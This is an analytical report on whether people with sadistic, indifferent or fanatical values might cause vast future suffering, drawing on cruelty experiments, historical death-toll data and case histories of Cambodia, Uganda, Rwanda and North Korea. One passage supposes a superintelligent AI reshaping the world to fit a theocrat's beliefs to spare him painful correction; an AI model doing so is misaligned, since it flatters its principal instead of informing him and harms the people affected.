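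Among students with high sadism scores, those who killed bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than those who did a different job. Among low scorers, killing bugs made no difference to pleasure. The high scorers were, if anything, in a worse mood overall, and the researchers suggest that sadists may use cruelty to make up for a general lack of good feelings. That would be encouraging, because such sadists might be content with some other source of pleasure.

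In the second experiment, another 71 students played a reaction-time game against an unseen opponent who did not exist. Before each round, both players set the strength of a blast of noise, from silence to 90 decibels, and the winner could inflict it on the loser for up to five seconds. The opponent always chose silence, so nothing provoked the students. Thirty-two of them could use the blast without doing any extra work. The other 39 first had to count how often a certain letter appeared in several paragraphs of nonsense, which was easy but very dull.

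When people could blast a stranger with noise without doing a dull task, psychopathy, narcissism and sadism all went with more aggression. When the blast required the task, only sadism did, according to the British Psychological Society's *A laboratory study of "everyday sadism"*. This is the only result here in which people put up with something unpleasant to hurt a stranger, so it is more direct evidence than any questionnaire of whether sadists would spend resources on cruelty. But the task took only a few minutes, and the victim suffered only a few seconds of loud noise.

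Both samples were small. In the bug experiment, the statistical range for the effect ran from almost nothing to more than a tenfold increase in the odds for each point on the sadism scale. In an earlier experiment by Reidy, Zeichner and Seibert, which Buckels and colleagues cite, an indirect test of sadism also predicted unprovoked noise blasts. *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy*, a larger study with about 380 participants, used written stories about harm. People with higher sadism scores said they were more willing to do similar harm (correlations of 0.37 to 0.44), but the scores were more weakly related to taking pleasure in the stories (0.13 to 0.22). So these scales may partly measure a lack of concern about hurting people rather than enjoyment of it.

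There are other gaps between these experiments and a person with malign values who holds a share of the future. The review *Sadism and Personality Disorders* notes that the links between personality and sadism are only correlations, which do not show that personality causes sadistic acts. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* adds that killing a bug is probably much less distressing than torturing a person. Some students may have killed bugs because they thought bugs feel nothing, or because they preferred a quick job to scrubbing toilets.

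It is also unclear whether the noise blasts expressed a wish for suffering. Buhler distinguishes sadism, which he defines as wanting more suffering for its own sake, from spite, which is wanting to frustrate what someone else wants. A student who blasts an opponent might want to hurt him or just annoy him. A spiteful person with a share of the future could be satisfied if his rivals failed to get what they wanted, and would have no reason to want a planet of victims unconnected to him. Buhler's definition of sadism also covers people who take no pleasure in suffering but think that someone deserves it, so it would include sincere supporters of hell.

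These experiments do not show how common strong sadism is. Buckels and colleagues compared students with each other, so a high scorer in a class of 71 is high only relative to that class. If one person in a hundred had a settled wish to torture, about half of all samples of this size would contain no such person. The results therefore describe ordinary people who differ a little in how much they like cruelty, and probably leave out the few who would use a galaxy for it. Buhler thinks it very unlikely by default that anyone would deliberately create astronomical suffering out of sadism, though he gives no number. An estimate that sadists alone make up a malign share of 2 percent would need far better evidence.

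### People who do not mind

Indifference is much easier to find. The fanaticism essay says that factory farming kills hundreds of billions of animals a year, a figure that presumably includes fish. Farms kill roughly seventy billion land animals a year for meat, about nine for every person on Earth. A small minority of people could not account for that many. If animals matter morally, most people in rich countries take part in causing suffering on a huge scale, though few of them want it.

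People's principles seem kinder than their behavior. According to the study of obedience, killing insects conflicts with norms of respect for animal life, and most adults find it unacceptable. Yet in Buckels and colleagues' experiment, 54 percent of the students chose to kill bugs or help kill them rather than clean a dirty toilet or endure ice water. This is stronger evidence of indifference than of sadism, because most of these students did not score high on cruelty and chose the killing just to avoid an unpleasant but harmless job. Some stopped after one or two bugs, which suggests that they had not expected to mind.

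A purchase of cheap chicken is harder to interpret. One buyer may care about the bird, but less than about the price. Another may think that one purchase changes nothing, but would vote for a law that made everyone pay more. If alternatives became equally cheap and tasty, both might switch, and the suffering would stop without changing anyone's values. So the scale of animal farming shows how little most people will give up to prevent suffering they don't see, but not that they would allow it if preventing it required no sacrifice.

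Digital minds may get even less concern than animals. The study of obedience mentions research in which people thought it more acceptable to harm animals than humans, and especially acceptable to harm inanimate objects. Software has no face, and many people will see it as an object whatever goes on inside it. The review of sadism describes how people who judge others mainly by their usefulness come to deny them moral status, and digital workers would exist to be useful. But it also reports that people who felt more similar to bugs killed fewer of them. A digital mind that talks like a person might benefit from the same effect, while one that silently sorts data would not.

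People can tell an interviewer that a sentient AI deserves kindness without giving anything up. The treatment of farm animals is the closest test of whether people act on such statements when kindness requires sacrifice, and the result is discouraging. Even people who care may prefer not to interfere. The fanaticism essay notes that most people do not want to intervene to reduce wild animal suffering, perhaps because they think that what is natural is good, or that causing harm is worse than allowing it.

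Indifferent holders could therefore do about as much damage in total as malicious ones, even though each does much less. If 80 percent of holders use 1 percent of their resources on processes that involve suffering, at r = 1, the harm is 0.008 of the future's potential value. If 0.1 percent of holders use all their resources for torture, at r = 10, the harm is 0.01. These numbers are invented, but the evidence that people are indifferent is far stronger than the evidence that one person in a thousand would devote a galaxy to torture.

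### Whether such values would survive reflection

Yudkowsky's essay on coherent extrapolated volition considers a terrorist group that builds an obedient superintelligence. He suggests that a group clever and careful enough to do this would probably also see that it might be wrong about morality. It would then tell the AI to work from the group's deeper principles and to include the rest of the world, which could remove most of the fanaticism. The fanaticism essay replies that the group might steal or adapt the technology without acquiring the humility needed to invent it, just as the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons without becoming any less dogmatic.

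Religious supporters of hell also have a reason within their own religion to change their minds. Christianity and Islam both hold that God made hell and reserves judgement for himself, so a human who built one would be committing blasphemy. According to the essay, there is no known case of a serious theologian proposing to build one. Many Christians also believe that God will eventually save everyone, or that the unsaved will cease to exist, and the Sufi tradition in Islam puts mercy before punishment. A believer who thought harder about his faith could easily drop the idea and remain a believer, provided he read scripture as most scholars do. But a few believers have tried to make prophecies come true themselves, and one of them might conclude that building hell was his duty.

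Secular respondents could not change their minds by studying scripture more carefully. China, where most people are atheists or agnostics, was among the three countries with the highest rates, so much of the wish to punish evidently does not come from religion. It may come from anger, which often subsides. The essay quotes the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who has described in gruesome detail what he would like to do to Hitler. Sapolsky is adamant that he would never want to act on the fantasy, because of what he knows about the causes of human behaviour. Someone who came to believe that nobody ultimately deserves to suffer would have no grounds for wanting anyone in hell. But philosophers who have thought about free will for decades still disagree about desert, and a person could reflect at length and come to believe in punishment more firmly.

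The case for pessimism is strongest for people who deny that learning more should change their beliefs. The essay imagines the leader of a theocracy in 2040 who gains control of a superintelligent AI after a lifetime of ordering torture and executions. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to persuade him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. To spare him that pain, it might change the world to fit his beliefs instead. He might also say, if asked what sort of man he wished he were, that he wished he were more devout.

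It is unclear how many people think like this, but they are not all rulers. In the World Values Survey, an international poll, more than 90 percent of Pakistanis and more than half of Iranians agreed that religion is always right when it conflicts with science. About 30 percent of Americans say they would keep their religious beliefs in such a conflict. In another study, 19 percent of participants leaned against the view that people should consider evidence that contradicts their beliefs. Many gentle people hold such views, which do not amount to support for torture. But if someone who holds them also has a cruel belief, argument may not change it.

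According to the essay, many people with dark traits know they have them and wish they did not, whereas fanatics are more likely to approve of their own wish to punish. Sadists may therefore be more open to change than fanatics. A sadist who is ashamed might ask an AI to remove the desire, though one who is not would keep it. Indifferent people probably have the best prospects of changing, because much of their behaviour depends on not looking at the suffering involved. But someone who suspects that looking more closely would mean giving something up has a reason not to look.

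The essay suggests one way to get fanatics to reflect, which is to tell them that if they are right, more knowledge can only vindicate them. A fanatic who is completely certain has no reason to refuse to reflect, so one who refuses probably has doubts he does not want to examine.

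## Death-toll data: which rulers and ideologies have done the most killing

Survey answers show little about what people would do with real power, but historians can roughly count how many people past rulers with such power killed. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists 116 wars, massacres and other episodes since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. Together they killed about 266 million people, and the ten deadliest account for 181 million of those deaths (68 percent).

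### What the count includes

The list covers only intentional killing, so it leaves out epidemics and accidental famines. It includes the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine in the early 1930s, because the evidence suggests that Stalin deliberately worsened it to crush Ukrainian independence movements. It excludes the famines in British India, which killed 25 to 30 million people, on the grounds that colonial rule and free-market doctrine made droughts deadlier but nobody planned the starvation. It also excludes about 30 million deaths from Mao's Great Leap Forward, which seem to have been the unintended result of delusional theories about farming. The Atlantic and Arab slave trades each killed more than 15 million people, but mostly before 1800.

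The rule is looser for three nineteenth-century cases: the Taiping Rebellion and the Dungan Revolt in China, and King Leopold II's rule over the Congo. The records are too poor to distinguish violent deaths from those caused by hunger and disease, so the essay counts them all. It estimates that violence directly caused only about half of the deaths in the two Chinese wars.

To compare regimes and motives, the essay uses only events that killed more than 500,000 people each, which together account for 253 million deaths. It classifies the same ethno-nationalist, communist and religious ideologies as fanatical here as in its estimate of the number of fanatics today.

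| Who did the killing | Deaths | Share of the 253 million |
|---|---|---|
| Fanatical actors of every kind | 174 million | 69% |
| Non-fanatical actors | 40 million | 16% |
| Totalitarian regimes | 153 million | 60% |
| Other authoritarian regimes | 76 million | 30% |
| Democracies | under 8 million | under 3% |

The first two rows group the deaths by motive, and the others group the same deaths by regime. About 39 million deaths are in neither motive group, presumably because the motives were mixed. Totalitarian regimes with fanatical ideologies killed 138 million people, more than half of the total. Fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst events, and the essay attributes the other two, the First World War and Leopold's Congo, mainly to great-power rivalry and greed.

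The same people chose these categories and assigned the events to them. They say they aren't historians and are unsure about many of the classifications, but they are confident about the main result because four cases seem beyond dispute: the Second World War, Stalin's Soviet Union, Mao's China and the Taiping Rebellion. Together, these almost certainly killed more than 100 million people. That is over half of the deaths in the ten worst events but only 38 percent of the 266 million, so the 69 percent figure also depends on less obvious cases.

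How famines are counted matters much more for the democratic share of deaths than for the fanatical share. Suppose we add the Great Leap Forward to the fanatical total and attribute the Indian famines to a democracy, although Britain ruled India without the consent of Indians. The fanatical share falls only to about 65 percent, while the democratic share rises to as much as 12 percent.

These deaths are also worth counting here because a list of intentional killings mostly misses the harm that indifferent rulers do. The Indian famines, the Great Leap Forward and the two slave trades together killed at least 85 million people, about a third as many as all 116 events on the list.

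### Rummel's count and its critics

The political scientist R. J. Rummel made the best-known independent count, and coined the word democide for a government's intentional killing of unarmed people. Democide includes genocide, massacres, deliberate famine and deaths in labour camps, but not soldiers killed in battle. The genocide scholar Barbara Harff reports in her 2017 assessment of his work that he first put the total for 1900 to 1986 at 169 million.

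*The 20th century’s Bloodiest “Megamurderers” according to Prof. R.J. Rummel* (2018) lists the nine rulers Rummel held responsible for the most deaths. Stalin comes first with 42 million, followed by Mao with 38 million and Hitler with 21 million. The other six are Chiang Kai-shek, Lenin, Tojo, Pol Pot, Yahya Khan and Tito. The first three account for 60 percent of the 169 million, and all nine for nearly three quarters. The killing is about as concentrated as in the fanaticism essay, although Rummel counted different things over a shorter period.

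Rummel's totals are much less secure than this pattern. Harff complains that he almost always chose numbers close to the highest guesses. Rummel later raised his total to 262 million, partly because he increased his figure for colonial killing and partly because he decided that the famine of the Great Leap Forward was intentional after all. Leader Maynard's *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022) gives a range of 80 to 200 million deaths in mass killings since 1900. Estimates for Cambodia under Pol Pot alone run from about 1.2 million to 3 million. But even if Rummel's figure for Stalin is twice the true toll, the three worst rulers would still account for 54 percent of the corrected total.

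Other datasets have a similar bias. *Appendix A to Mass Atrocities and Their Prevention* (Anderton and Brauer 2020) combines several academic lists of episodes in which a state killed at least 1,000 civilians. It generally averages a source's high and low figures, but where two lists cover the same episode, it keeps the higher estimate.

### Whether power selects killers

Rummel thought "power kills, and absolute power kills absolutely". Harff replies that power permits mass killing but is not its root cause. She points to Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan, which are among the most authoritarian states but have executed only hundreds of people. Democracies have also committed mass killings. In 1989–90, Sri Lanka's elected government sent military squads after members and suspected supporters of a rebel party, and the squads killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people.

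In her own statistical work, Harff found that when a state fails and other risk factors are present, genocide or political mass murder is three and a half times more likely under an autocracy than under a democracy. This gap is much smaller than the fanaticism essay's 60 percent versus 3 percent. Harff measured how often such killing happens, while the essay's figures are based on total deaths, and totalitarian regimes committed most of the largest episodes.

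The essay argues that fanatics build totalitarian states more often than such states produce fanatics. Hitler set out his racial theories and his approval of violence in *Mein Kampf* almost a decade before he took office, and Lenin was calling for a "bloody war of extermination" in 1906. If this is right, power mainly gave these men the means to do what they already wanted, rather than corrupting them.

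We can't use a list of the worst killers to estimate how likely an autocrat is to become one, because the list leaves out autocrats who killed few people. If the twentieth century had 500 autocratic rulers, an invented but plausible number, Rummel's nine would be about 2 percent of them.

The record of the largest states is more alarming. At the end of 1941, seven great powers were at war: the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, China, Germany, Japan and Italy. Men on Rummel's list led four of them. If one of the seven leaders, chosen at random, had come to rule the world, he would more likely than not have been one of the century's worst killers. But dividing the future equally among the seven would also have given those four men more than half of it. That year was exceptionally bad, and the example supports neither a single ruler nor a division among existing powers.

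### Killing as an end and killing as a means

A high death toll doesn't show that a ruler wanted people to suffer. Harff cites research showing that governments often commit genocide just after an abrupt change of power, when new leaders suppress their opponents, and that civilians are most at risk in civil wars where the rebels are strong. Rulers in these situations kill to keep power, and Davidson suggests they might stop once they have no rivals left.

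However, war explains only part of the record. Anderton and Brauer matched atrocities by states since 1900 with wars, including wars that had no obvious connection to the atrocity. Even so, fewer than half of the atrocities began after a war had started.

Other research suggests that the motives are hard to separate. Eswaran (2021), in *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, models atrocities between 1800 and 2020 as attempts to gain territory, made worse by hostility between groups. He finds that religion, ethnicity and political ideology are all associated with atrocities, and religion more strongly than ethnicity. These associations can't show what the killers would have done if they already had all the territory they wanted.

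Even a fanatic who kills for his ideology may only want his enemies gone. The Nazis tried to create a Europe without Jews, and a region of space where no Jews had ever lived might have satisfied them. Such a ruler is extremely dangerous to the people he already controls, but he has no reason to create new victims. Stalin's police tortured hundreds of thousands of people, largely to extract confessions before shooting them. Islamic State fighters burned prisoners alive and proudly distributed films of it, which is closer to wanting suffering for its own sake, but they killed a tiny fraction of the number Stalin did.

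Death tolls also leave out people who suffer but survive. The fanaticism essay puts the number of people killed by North Korea's regime in recent decades at a few hundred thousand, roughly a thousandth of the deaths on its list. Yet nearly half of the country's 26 million people are malnourished, and its prison camps use forced labour and torture. Someone who cares mainly about extreme suffering would rank this regime far higher than someone who counts only deaths would. No comparable figures for torture or misery go back to 1800, so the ranking of regimes by suffering is unknown.

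### The part of liberal states

The low figure for democracies depends partly on who gets the blame when one government kills and another helps. In a public discussion of the essay, an Indonesian doctoral student in sociology raised the anti-communist massacres of 1965–66, in which 500,000 to a million Indonesians died. Western powers gave the killers encouragement and intelligence. The student argued that a worldview can be dangerous without looking fanatical, especially when its holders see it as rational, universal and benevolent.

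One of the essay's writers agreed that the United States bore substantial responsibility for these killings, the Vietnam War and Pinochet's coup in Chile, but blamed fanatical anti-communism and saw such acts as democracies failing to live up to their own principles. Other readers objected that Marxists defend communism similarly by saying that Stalin betrayed it, and that British officials used liberal economic ideas to justify inaction during famines. The writer answered that the CIA had to hide its operations from Congress and the public because they broke the system's own rules, and that the United States later declassified the documents. Leninist parties, the writer argued, by contrast abolish checks on power as a matter of doctrine.

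The contrast is fair, but declassification came decades too late to help the Indonesians who died. The answer also weakens the link between democracy and safety, because it implies that fanatics can direct a democracy's foreign policy. And if anyone who takes part in a large enough massacre counts as a fanatic, the finding that fanatics do most of the killing becomes hard to disprove.

Attributing a million Indonesian deaths to the United States would add only 0.4 percentage points to the democratic share, far less than the Indian famines would. The case matters more as an example of how a holder with good values at home may help a malign one abroad because they share an enemy.

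### How small the fanatical share is now

Three governments are clearly fanatical, those of Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Their countries have about 2 percent of the world's people and produce 0.5 percent of its output. Some past fanatical regimes were much larger. In 1950 Stalin and Mao together ruled nearly 30 percent of humanity, and by Rummel's figures they were responsible for 47 percent of the twentieth century's democide, about 1.6 times their share of the population. Pol Pot ruled less than 0.2 percent of the world's people and was responsible for more than 1 percent of the deaths, about seven times his share. At those ratios, regimes with 2 percent of the world's people would do between 3 and 14 percent of the killing. The harm ratio r also depends on how much good other holders do, so these ratios are not estimates of it.

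The 0.5 percent figure also depends on which states count as fanatical. The essay describes Russia, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan as authoritarian states with some worrying ideological tendencies, but far from truly fanatical. Including them would raise the share to about 4 percent of world output, and the harm ratio needed to cancel the good done with the rest would fall from about 200 to 24.

The share that the worst value systems would get can also change quickly. A division of the world's resources in 1942 would have given Nazi Germany most of Europe. China's rulers replaced Mao's ideology with pragmatic economic management after his death, without a military defeat. Support for such rulers can also grow. Approval of Stalin among Russians rose from 28 percent in 2012 to 63 percent in 2023.

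Another reader of the essay argued that the real danger is unequal power, as when the Mongols or European colonisers attacked much weaker peoples, and that spreading power more widely would let victims fight back. The reply was that war and mass killing were unusually rare between about 1990 and 2015, when the United States was far stronger than any other country. Twenty-five years under one democratic power is weak evidence about dominance in general. But spreading power among governments protects people only from foreign governments, and most of Stalin's and Mao's victims were their own subjects. According to Rummel, governments in the twentieth century killed about six times as many civilians as the number of soldiers who died in that century's wars.

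## Case histories: when state borders protected mass killing

No foreign government seriously tried to rescue the people whom Stalin and Mao killed at home. If the future were divided so that each holder had full authority over its own territory, a malign holder's victims would be in much the same position. States have followed a similar rule since 1945, so their record is some evidence of how often outsiders help and what stops them when they don't.

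### What the rule forbids and what it is good for

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter of 1945 prohibits states from threatening or using force against the "territorial integrity or political independence of any state". Article 2(7) prohibits the UN itself from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. Chapter I of the Charter also sets out the principle that all members are sovereign equals.

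A state under attack may still defend itself. The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force under Chapter VII, which deals with threats to peace, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the decision. Neither article stops a government from condemning a neighbour's massacres, refusing to trade with it or taking in its refugees.

The ban on force has probably prevented a good deal of conquest. The political scientist Mark Zacher calculated in *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001) that about 80 percent of wars over territory before 1945 ended with land changing hands, compared with about 30 percent after. Nuclear weapons and American power may explain part of the drop. Small states gain the most from the ban, since few could hold off a strong neighbour alone. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council authorised force, and a coalition drove the Iraqis out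 within seven months. Russia's annexations in Ukraine show that the ban is much less effective against a nuclear power with a Security Council veto.

The ban also denies states the right to appoint themselves rescuers. In practice, only governments with strong armies could use that right, and they would decide for themselves when a rescue was necessary.

### Cambodia, 1975–79

The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement led by Pol Pot, took Cambodia's capital in April 1975, emptied the cities and forced the population to work on the land. In less than four years they caused the deaths of at least 1.2 million of the country's roughly eight million people.

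The Khmer Rouge expelled nearly all foreigners, so outsiders had to rely on refugees for information. Those who reached Thailand described executions and starvation from the first months, and in 1977 a French priest, François Ponchaud, published a book based on such accounts. Some Western writers doubted the refugees. But in April 1978 President Carter called the regime the worst violator of human rights in the world, so by then the American government had little doubt that the accounts were broadly true. That August, Senator George McGovern, a leading opponent of the Vietnam War, called for an international force to stop the killing. The Carter administration did not take up the idea.

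Most governments had enough reason to stay out of Cambodia without appealing to international law. The United States had just lost the war in Vietnam and was improving its relations with China, which armed the Khmer Rouge. Neighbouring non-communist governments feared Vietnam more than they feared Pol Pot.

Vietnam ended the killing in Cambodia for its own reasons. Khmer Rouge forces had repeatedly attacked Vietnamese border towns, according to UNU-CPR's *Responses to Use of Force Situations* (2024), a collection of cases from a United Nations University research centre. Vietnam invaded in December 1978, controlled Cambodia within weeks and installed a friendly government. It said that its troops were defending the border and that Cambodians had overthrown Pol Pot themselves, and did not claim to be rescuing anyone.

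The Security Council had held no meeting on the massacres, but it held three on the invasion between January and March 1979, according to UNU-CPR's *Good Offices and Mediation*. The Soviet Union, Vietnam's ally, vetoed two draft resolutions. One, which called for all foreign forces to leave, had the support of 13 of the 15 members.

The General Assembly then had to decide who represented Cambodia, and it chose the government that had done the killing. The Khmer Rouge delegation won the second such vote, in 1980, by 74 to 35 with 32 abstentions, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Pol Pot's delegation seated again by UN*. From 1982 a coalition that included the Khmer Rouge held the seat for the rest of the decade.

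Supporters of the Khmer Rouge delegation said they did not excuse its atrocities, but that seating the new government would condone an invasion. In the United Nations debate, one delegate answered that he had heard some of the same legal arguments for 21 years in the dispute over a permanent member's seat, meaning China's, which the communist government did not take until 1971. According to the UN General Assembly record for 1979, Austria criticised both the outside interference and the Khmer Rouge's crimes, so delegates could object to the invasion without playing down the murders.

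The rule against intervention therefore did little to protect the Khmer Rouge while they were killing. It helped them much more afterwards, when it gave their allies a respectable reason to let them keep Cambodia's UN seat. China, one of those allies, also wanted to punish Vietnam, and invaded its northern provinces in February 1979. But the fear of Vietnam was real too. Its army stayed in Cambodia for ten years, and neighbouring Thailand had reason to worry that accepting this invasion might encourage another.

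### Uganda, 1971–79

Idi Amin, an army officer who seized power in Uganda in 1971, is thought to have had up to 300,000 people murdered, according to *Abnormal*, an article on whether his overthrow was a humanitarian intervention. Foreign governments knew a great deal about him. In 1972 he expelled most of the country's Asian population in front of the world's press, and in 1977 his men killed the Anglican archbishop. In between, the Organisation of African Unity held its summit in Kampala, the capital, and made Amin its chairman for a year.

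The OAU's charter also forbade interference in members' internal affairs. African governments took this seriously because most of their countries were newly independent, many had borders drawn by Europeans, and nearly all were vulnerable to rebels with foreign backing. Leaders with opponents in exile had an interest in a rule that discouraged neighbours from arming those opponents. So the rule against interference probably protected Amin more than it protected Pol Pot.

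Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, had given refuge to Milton Obote, the Ugandan president Amin overthrew, and to about a thousand of Obote's followers. In 1972 these followers attacked Uganda on Obote's orders and failed. *Abnormal* argues that the motive was only partly humanitarian, since Obote and Nyerere also wanted Obote back in power.

Nyerere sent his own army only after Amin's troops had occupied and annexed a strip of north-western Tanzania in late 1978. The Tanzanians drove them out and then advanced into Uganda, while Nyerere tried to hide how far his army was involved. Facts on File's *Ugandan Capital Falls to Invaders* (1979) reported that about 5,000 Tanzanian soldiers and 3,000 Ugandan exiles entered Kampala on 11 April 1979 and that residents cheered them.

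Tanzania's invasion of Uganda broke the OAU's charter, and the presidents of Nigeria and Sudan criticised it. At the organisation's summit that July, Uganda's new president, Godfrey Binaisa, replied that half a million Ugandans had died under Amin, according to the newspaper report *O.A.U. parley erupts into violent row*. He also threatened to ask the summit to condemn Equatorial Guinea and the Central African Empire, which he said massacred children "while you sit here and do nothing". Most African governments were quietly glad to see Amin go, and the OAU did not punish Tanzania.

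*The Ugandan–Tanzanian War*, a legal case study, finds that Tanzania's justifications were vague and wide-ranging, and that the facts only partly support the later view of the war as an early humanitarian intervention. It concludes that other governments were willing to overlook an illegal invasion.

Killing continued in parts of Uganda after Amin fell. During the war, attackers slaughtered Ugandan Nubians and razed their neighbourhoods, and many survivors fled to Kenya and Sudan. The EastAfrican's *Dar’s Amin ouster*, an opinion piece, calls this one of the region's most covered-up massacres. Tanzania had removed Amin but was unable to provide a better ruler. Obote returned to power in 1980 after a disputed election, and by most estimates at least 100,000 people died in the civil war that followed.

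### Rwanda, 1994

In April 1994 Hutu extremists took control of Rwanda's government after the president's plane was shot down. In about a hundred days, their soldiers and militias, joined by ordinary civilians, killed about 800,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority.

The UN already had soldiers in Rwanda, with the government's consent, to monitor a peace agreement with the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mainly Tutsi rebel army. The force had been weak from the start. The United Nations' independent inquiry (1999) records that the secretary-general asked in September 1993 for 2,548 troops, including two infantry battalions, but the Security Council authorised the deployment of only one battalion. In January 1994 the force's commander, Roméo Dallaire, told headquarters that an informant had reported hidden weapons and plans to kill Tutsi. Headquarters forbade him to seize the weapons.

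On 21 April 1994, with tens of thousands of civilians already dead, the UN Security Council cut its peacekeeping force in Rwanda to about 270. Leopold (1994), in *UN Council to reduce Rwanda peacekeepers to 270*, reported for Reuters that the vote was unanimous and that members interrupted a long debate on Bosnia to hold it. Rwanda held a temporary seat on the Council that year, so the representative of the government organising the massacres also voted for the cut. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 912* (1994), which made the cut, condemned the violence in Rwanda and strongly condemned attacks on UN personnel.

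In the UN Security Council (1994) record on Rwanda, one delegate rejects a complete withdrawal as "defeatist" but says that nobody could raise a larger force immediately. He does not argue that Rwanda's sovereignty ruled one out. The United States had lost 18 soldiers in a single battle in Somalia six months earlier. Belgium had just lost ten peacekeepers in Rwanda, was withdrawing the rest of its troops and encouraged other countries to do the same.

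On 17 May the Council changed course and approved up to 5,500 troops, according to *Massacres, 'mindless violence and carnage' rage in Rwanda* (1994). But governments were slow to provide them, and UN Peacekeeping's *Historical Background* dates the force's full deployment to October 1994 or later. By then the RPF had won the war and ended the genocide, though its soldiers also killed thousands of civilians.

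It is hard to blame the law for the failure to stop the killing in Rwanda, because legal permission came quickly once a capable state wanted to go. In June 1994 the UN Security Council authorised a French military operation in the south-west of the country because France, which had backed the old government, offered to send troops. The UN's independent inquiry found that the peacekeeping force suffered from a chronic lack of resources and political priority.

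Estimates differ on how many lives a willing rescuer could have saved. Dallaire maintained that 5,000 well-equipped troops could have prevented most of the killing if they had arrived early. In *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention* (2001), the political scientist Alan Kuperman argues that the US government could not have been sure of a nationwide genocide until about 20 April, and that even a large American operation launched then would have saved about 125,000 Tutsi, a quarter of those he thinks died. His estimate implies a severe limit on what armies can do against fast killing, though saving 125,000 people would still be among the most successful rescues in history.

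### North Korea

The evidence is more detailed for North Korea than it was for Cambodia, although the regime lets almost nobody in. The UN Commission of Inquiry (2014) used satellite images and testimony from former guards and prisoners to estimate that the state held between 80,000 and 120,000 people in four political prison camps. Hundreds of thousands of prisoners had died there over five decades from starvation, forced labour, torture and execution. Guards forced pregnant prisoners to have abortions and killed newborn babies. The inquiry concluded that the state was committing crimes against humanity and asked the Security Council to refer the situation to the International Criminal Court, which the Council has never done.

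The abuses in North Korea continue. *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2025), by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), draws on interviews with 314 victims and witnesses who left the country after 2013. At least four political camps still operate. New laws have extended the death penalty to acts such as sharing foreign films, and better surveillance makes it harder to escape punishment through bribery. The government has also put thousands of orphans and street children to work in coal mines and other dangerous places. Former detainees reported slightly less violence by guards, and the state is now less strict about imprisoning offenders' relatives. But OHCHR concludes that "no other population is under such restrictions in today's world".

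In October 2026 a senior UN official told the General Assembly's human rights committee that the situation in North Korea had still not improved (Voice of America Korean service, 2026). North Korea's delegate called such documents a tool for interfering in the internal affairs of sovereign states. Later that month the UN's special rapporteur on the country said that the number of capital offences had risen from 8 to 16 since 2015. At the same session, China, Russia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Iran objected to monitoring individual countries (Voice of America, 2026).

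China has protected the regime for decades. It sends escapees back, although the inquiry found that they commonly face torture, prison and sometimes execution. Russia now protects the regime too. Brookings' *Why further sanctions against North Korea could be tough to add* describes how both countries vetoed stronger sanctions over missile tests on 26 May 2022, while the other 13 Security Council members voted for them. Two years later Russia used its veto to end the panel that monitored existing sanctions, which will weaken those sanctions further, according to Chatham House's *Russia’s veto on UN sanctions monitoring will further embolden North Korea* (2024).

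In return, North Korea helps arm Russia. 38 North's *Deterring an Emerging Nuclear Axis in Northeast Asia* (2024) cites an American estimate that it sent more than 10,000 containers of munitions and related supplies from September 2023. Such supplies can make a regime that starves its own people a valuable ally to a country at war.

North Korea's nuclear weapons make an armed rescue of its people close to unthinkable. The Cato Institute's *Will China Solve North Korea Problem* argues that Pyongyang watched the United States attack Serbia, Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya, and would probably take even a limited strike for the start of an attempt to overthrow it, leaving it nothing to lose by using everything it had. A commentary from Seton Hall University warned that the chance for "timely and decisive" action was disappearing as the arsenal grew.

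Nuclear weapons have made intervening in North Korea more dangerous, but they cannot explain why other states did not intervene in earlier decades. North Korea first tested one in 2006, long after it built the camps and after the famine of the 1990s. The inquiry blamed the state's decisions for at least hundreds of thousands of deaths in that famine. Before the first test, North Korean artillery could already reach Seoul, and China had a treaty obligation to defend its ally. The United States had fought China in Korea in the 1950s and did not want to do so again.

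Even measures that carry no risk of war have lost support. The UN's human rights committee adopted its annual resolution on North Korea without a vote for ten years. In November 2026 the United States demanded a vote and then abstained, because the text mentioned a possible ICC referral. The resolution passed 95 to 14, with 58 abstentions. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. forces first vote in a decade on North Korea human rights* (2026) notes that Washington was in conflict with the court and also seeking another summit with Kim Jong Un. The text no longer cites the inquiry's finding that the state committed crimes against humanity.

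### How much the law itself mattered

In 2005 the UN's members accepted a responsibility to protect people from genocide and similar crimes when their own governments fail to do so. If the law had been the main obstacle to intervention, this should have made a visible difference to North Korea. Lea-Henry (2020), in *A Framework for Avoiding Human Rights Scrutiny*, argues that the country should have faced an intervention under the letter of the doctrine, but none took place. The Asia Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect calls North Korea a "hard case", largely because only the Security Council can order binding measures, and China and Russia can veto them.

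The journalist and diplomat Samantha Power made the best-known argument that a lack of will was to blame. In *A Problem from Hell* (2002), she examined how American governments responded to genocides across the twentieth century, including those in Cambodia and Rwanda. She found that officials usually knew enough to act and could have helped with measures far short of invasion. They did little because no important interest was at stake and no president had suffered politically for doing nothing. Her argument fits Rwanda especially well, because the Security Council could have kept 2,500 peacekeepers there without breaking any rule, but it withdrew most of them.

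The political scientist Nicholas Wheeler gives norms a larger role in *Saving Strangers* (2000), a study of interventions during and after the Cold War. He argues that governments are reluctant to act in ways they cannot plausibly justify to others, so their choices depend partly on which reasons count as legitimate. This would explain why Vietnam and Tanzania cited attacks on their borders, rather than the killing of civilians, to justify their invasions. If rescue had been an accepted reason for war, some government might have acted sooner, or found more allies when it did.

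The fall of Pol Pot and Amin in early 1979 comes close to a test of these views. Within about three months, Vietnam and Tanzania each overthrew a murderous neighbouring government that had attacked first, and both went well beyond self-defence. Vietnam faced vetoed Security Council resolutions, a Chinese attack and a decade of isolation, while Uganda's new government took its seat at the UN without a struggle. Other governments had better grounds for complaint against Vietnam, which stayed far longer and controlled its neighbour much more tightly. But Vietnam also had China and the United States against it, while Tanzania had few powerful enemies, and alliances seem to have decided how strictly other states applied the law.

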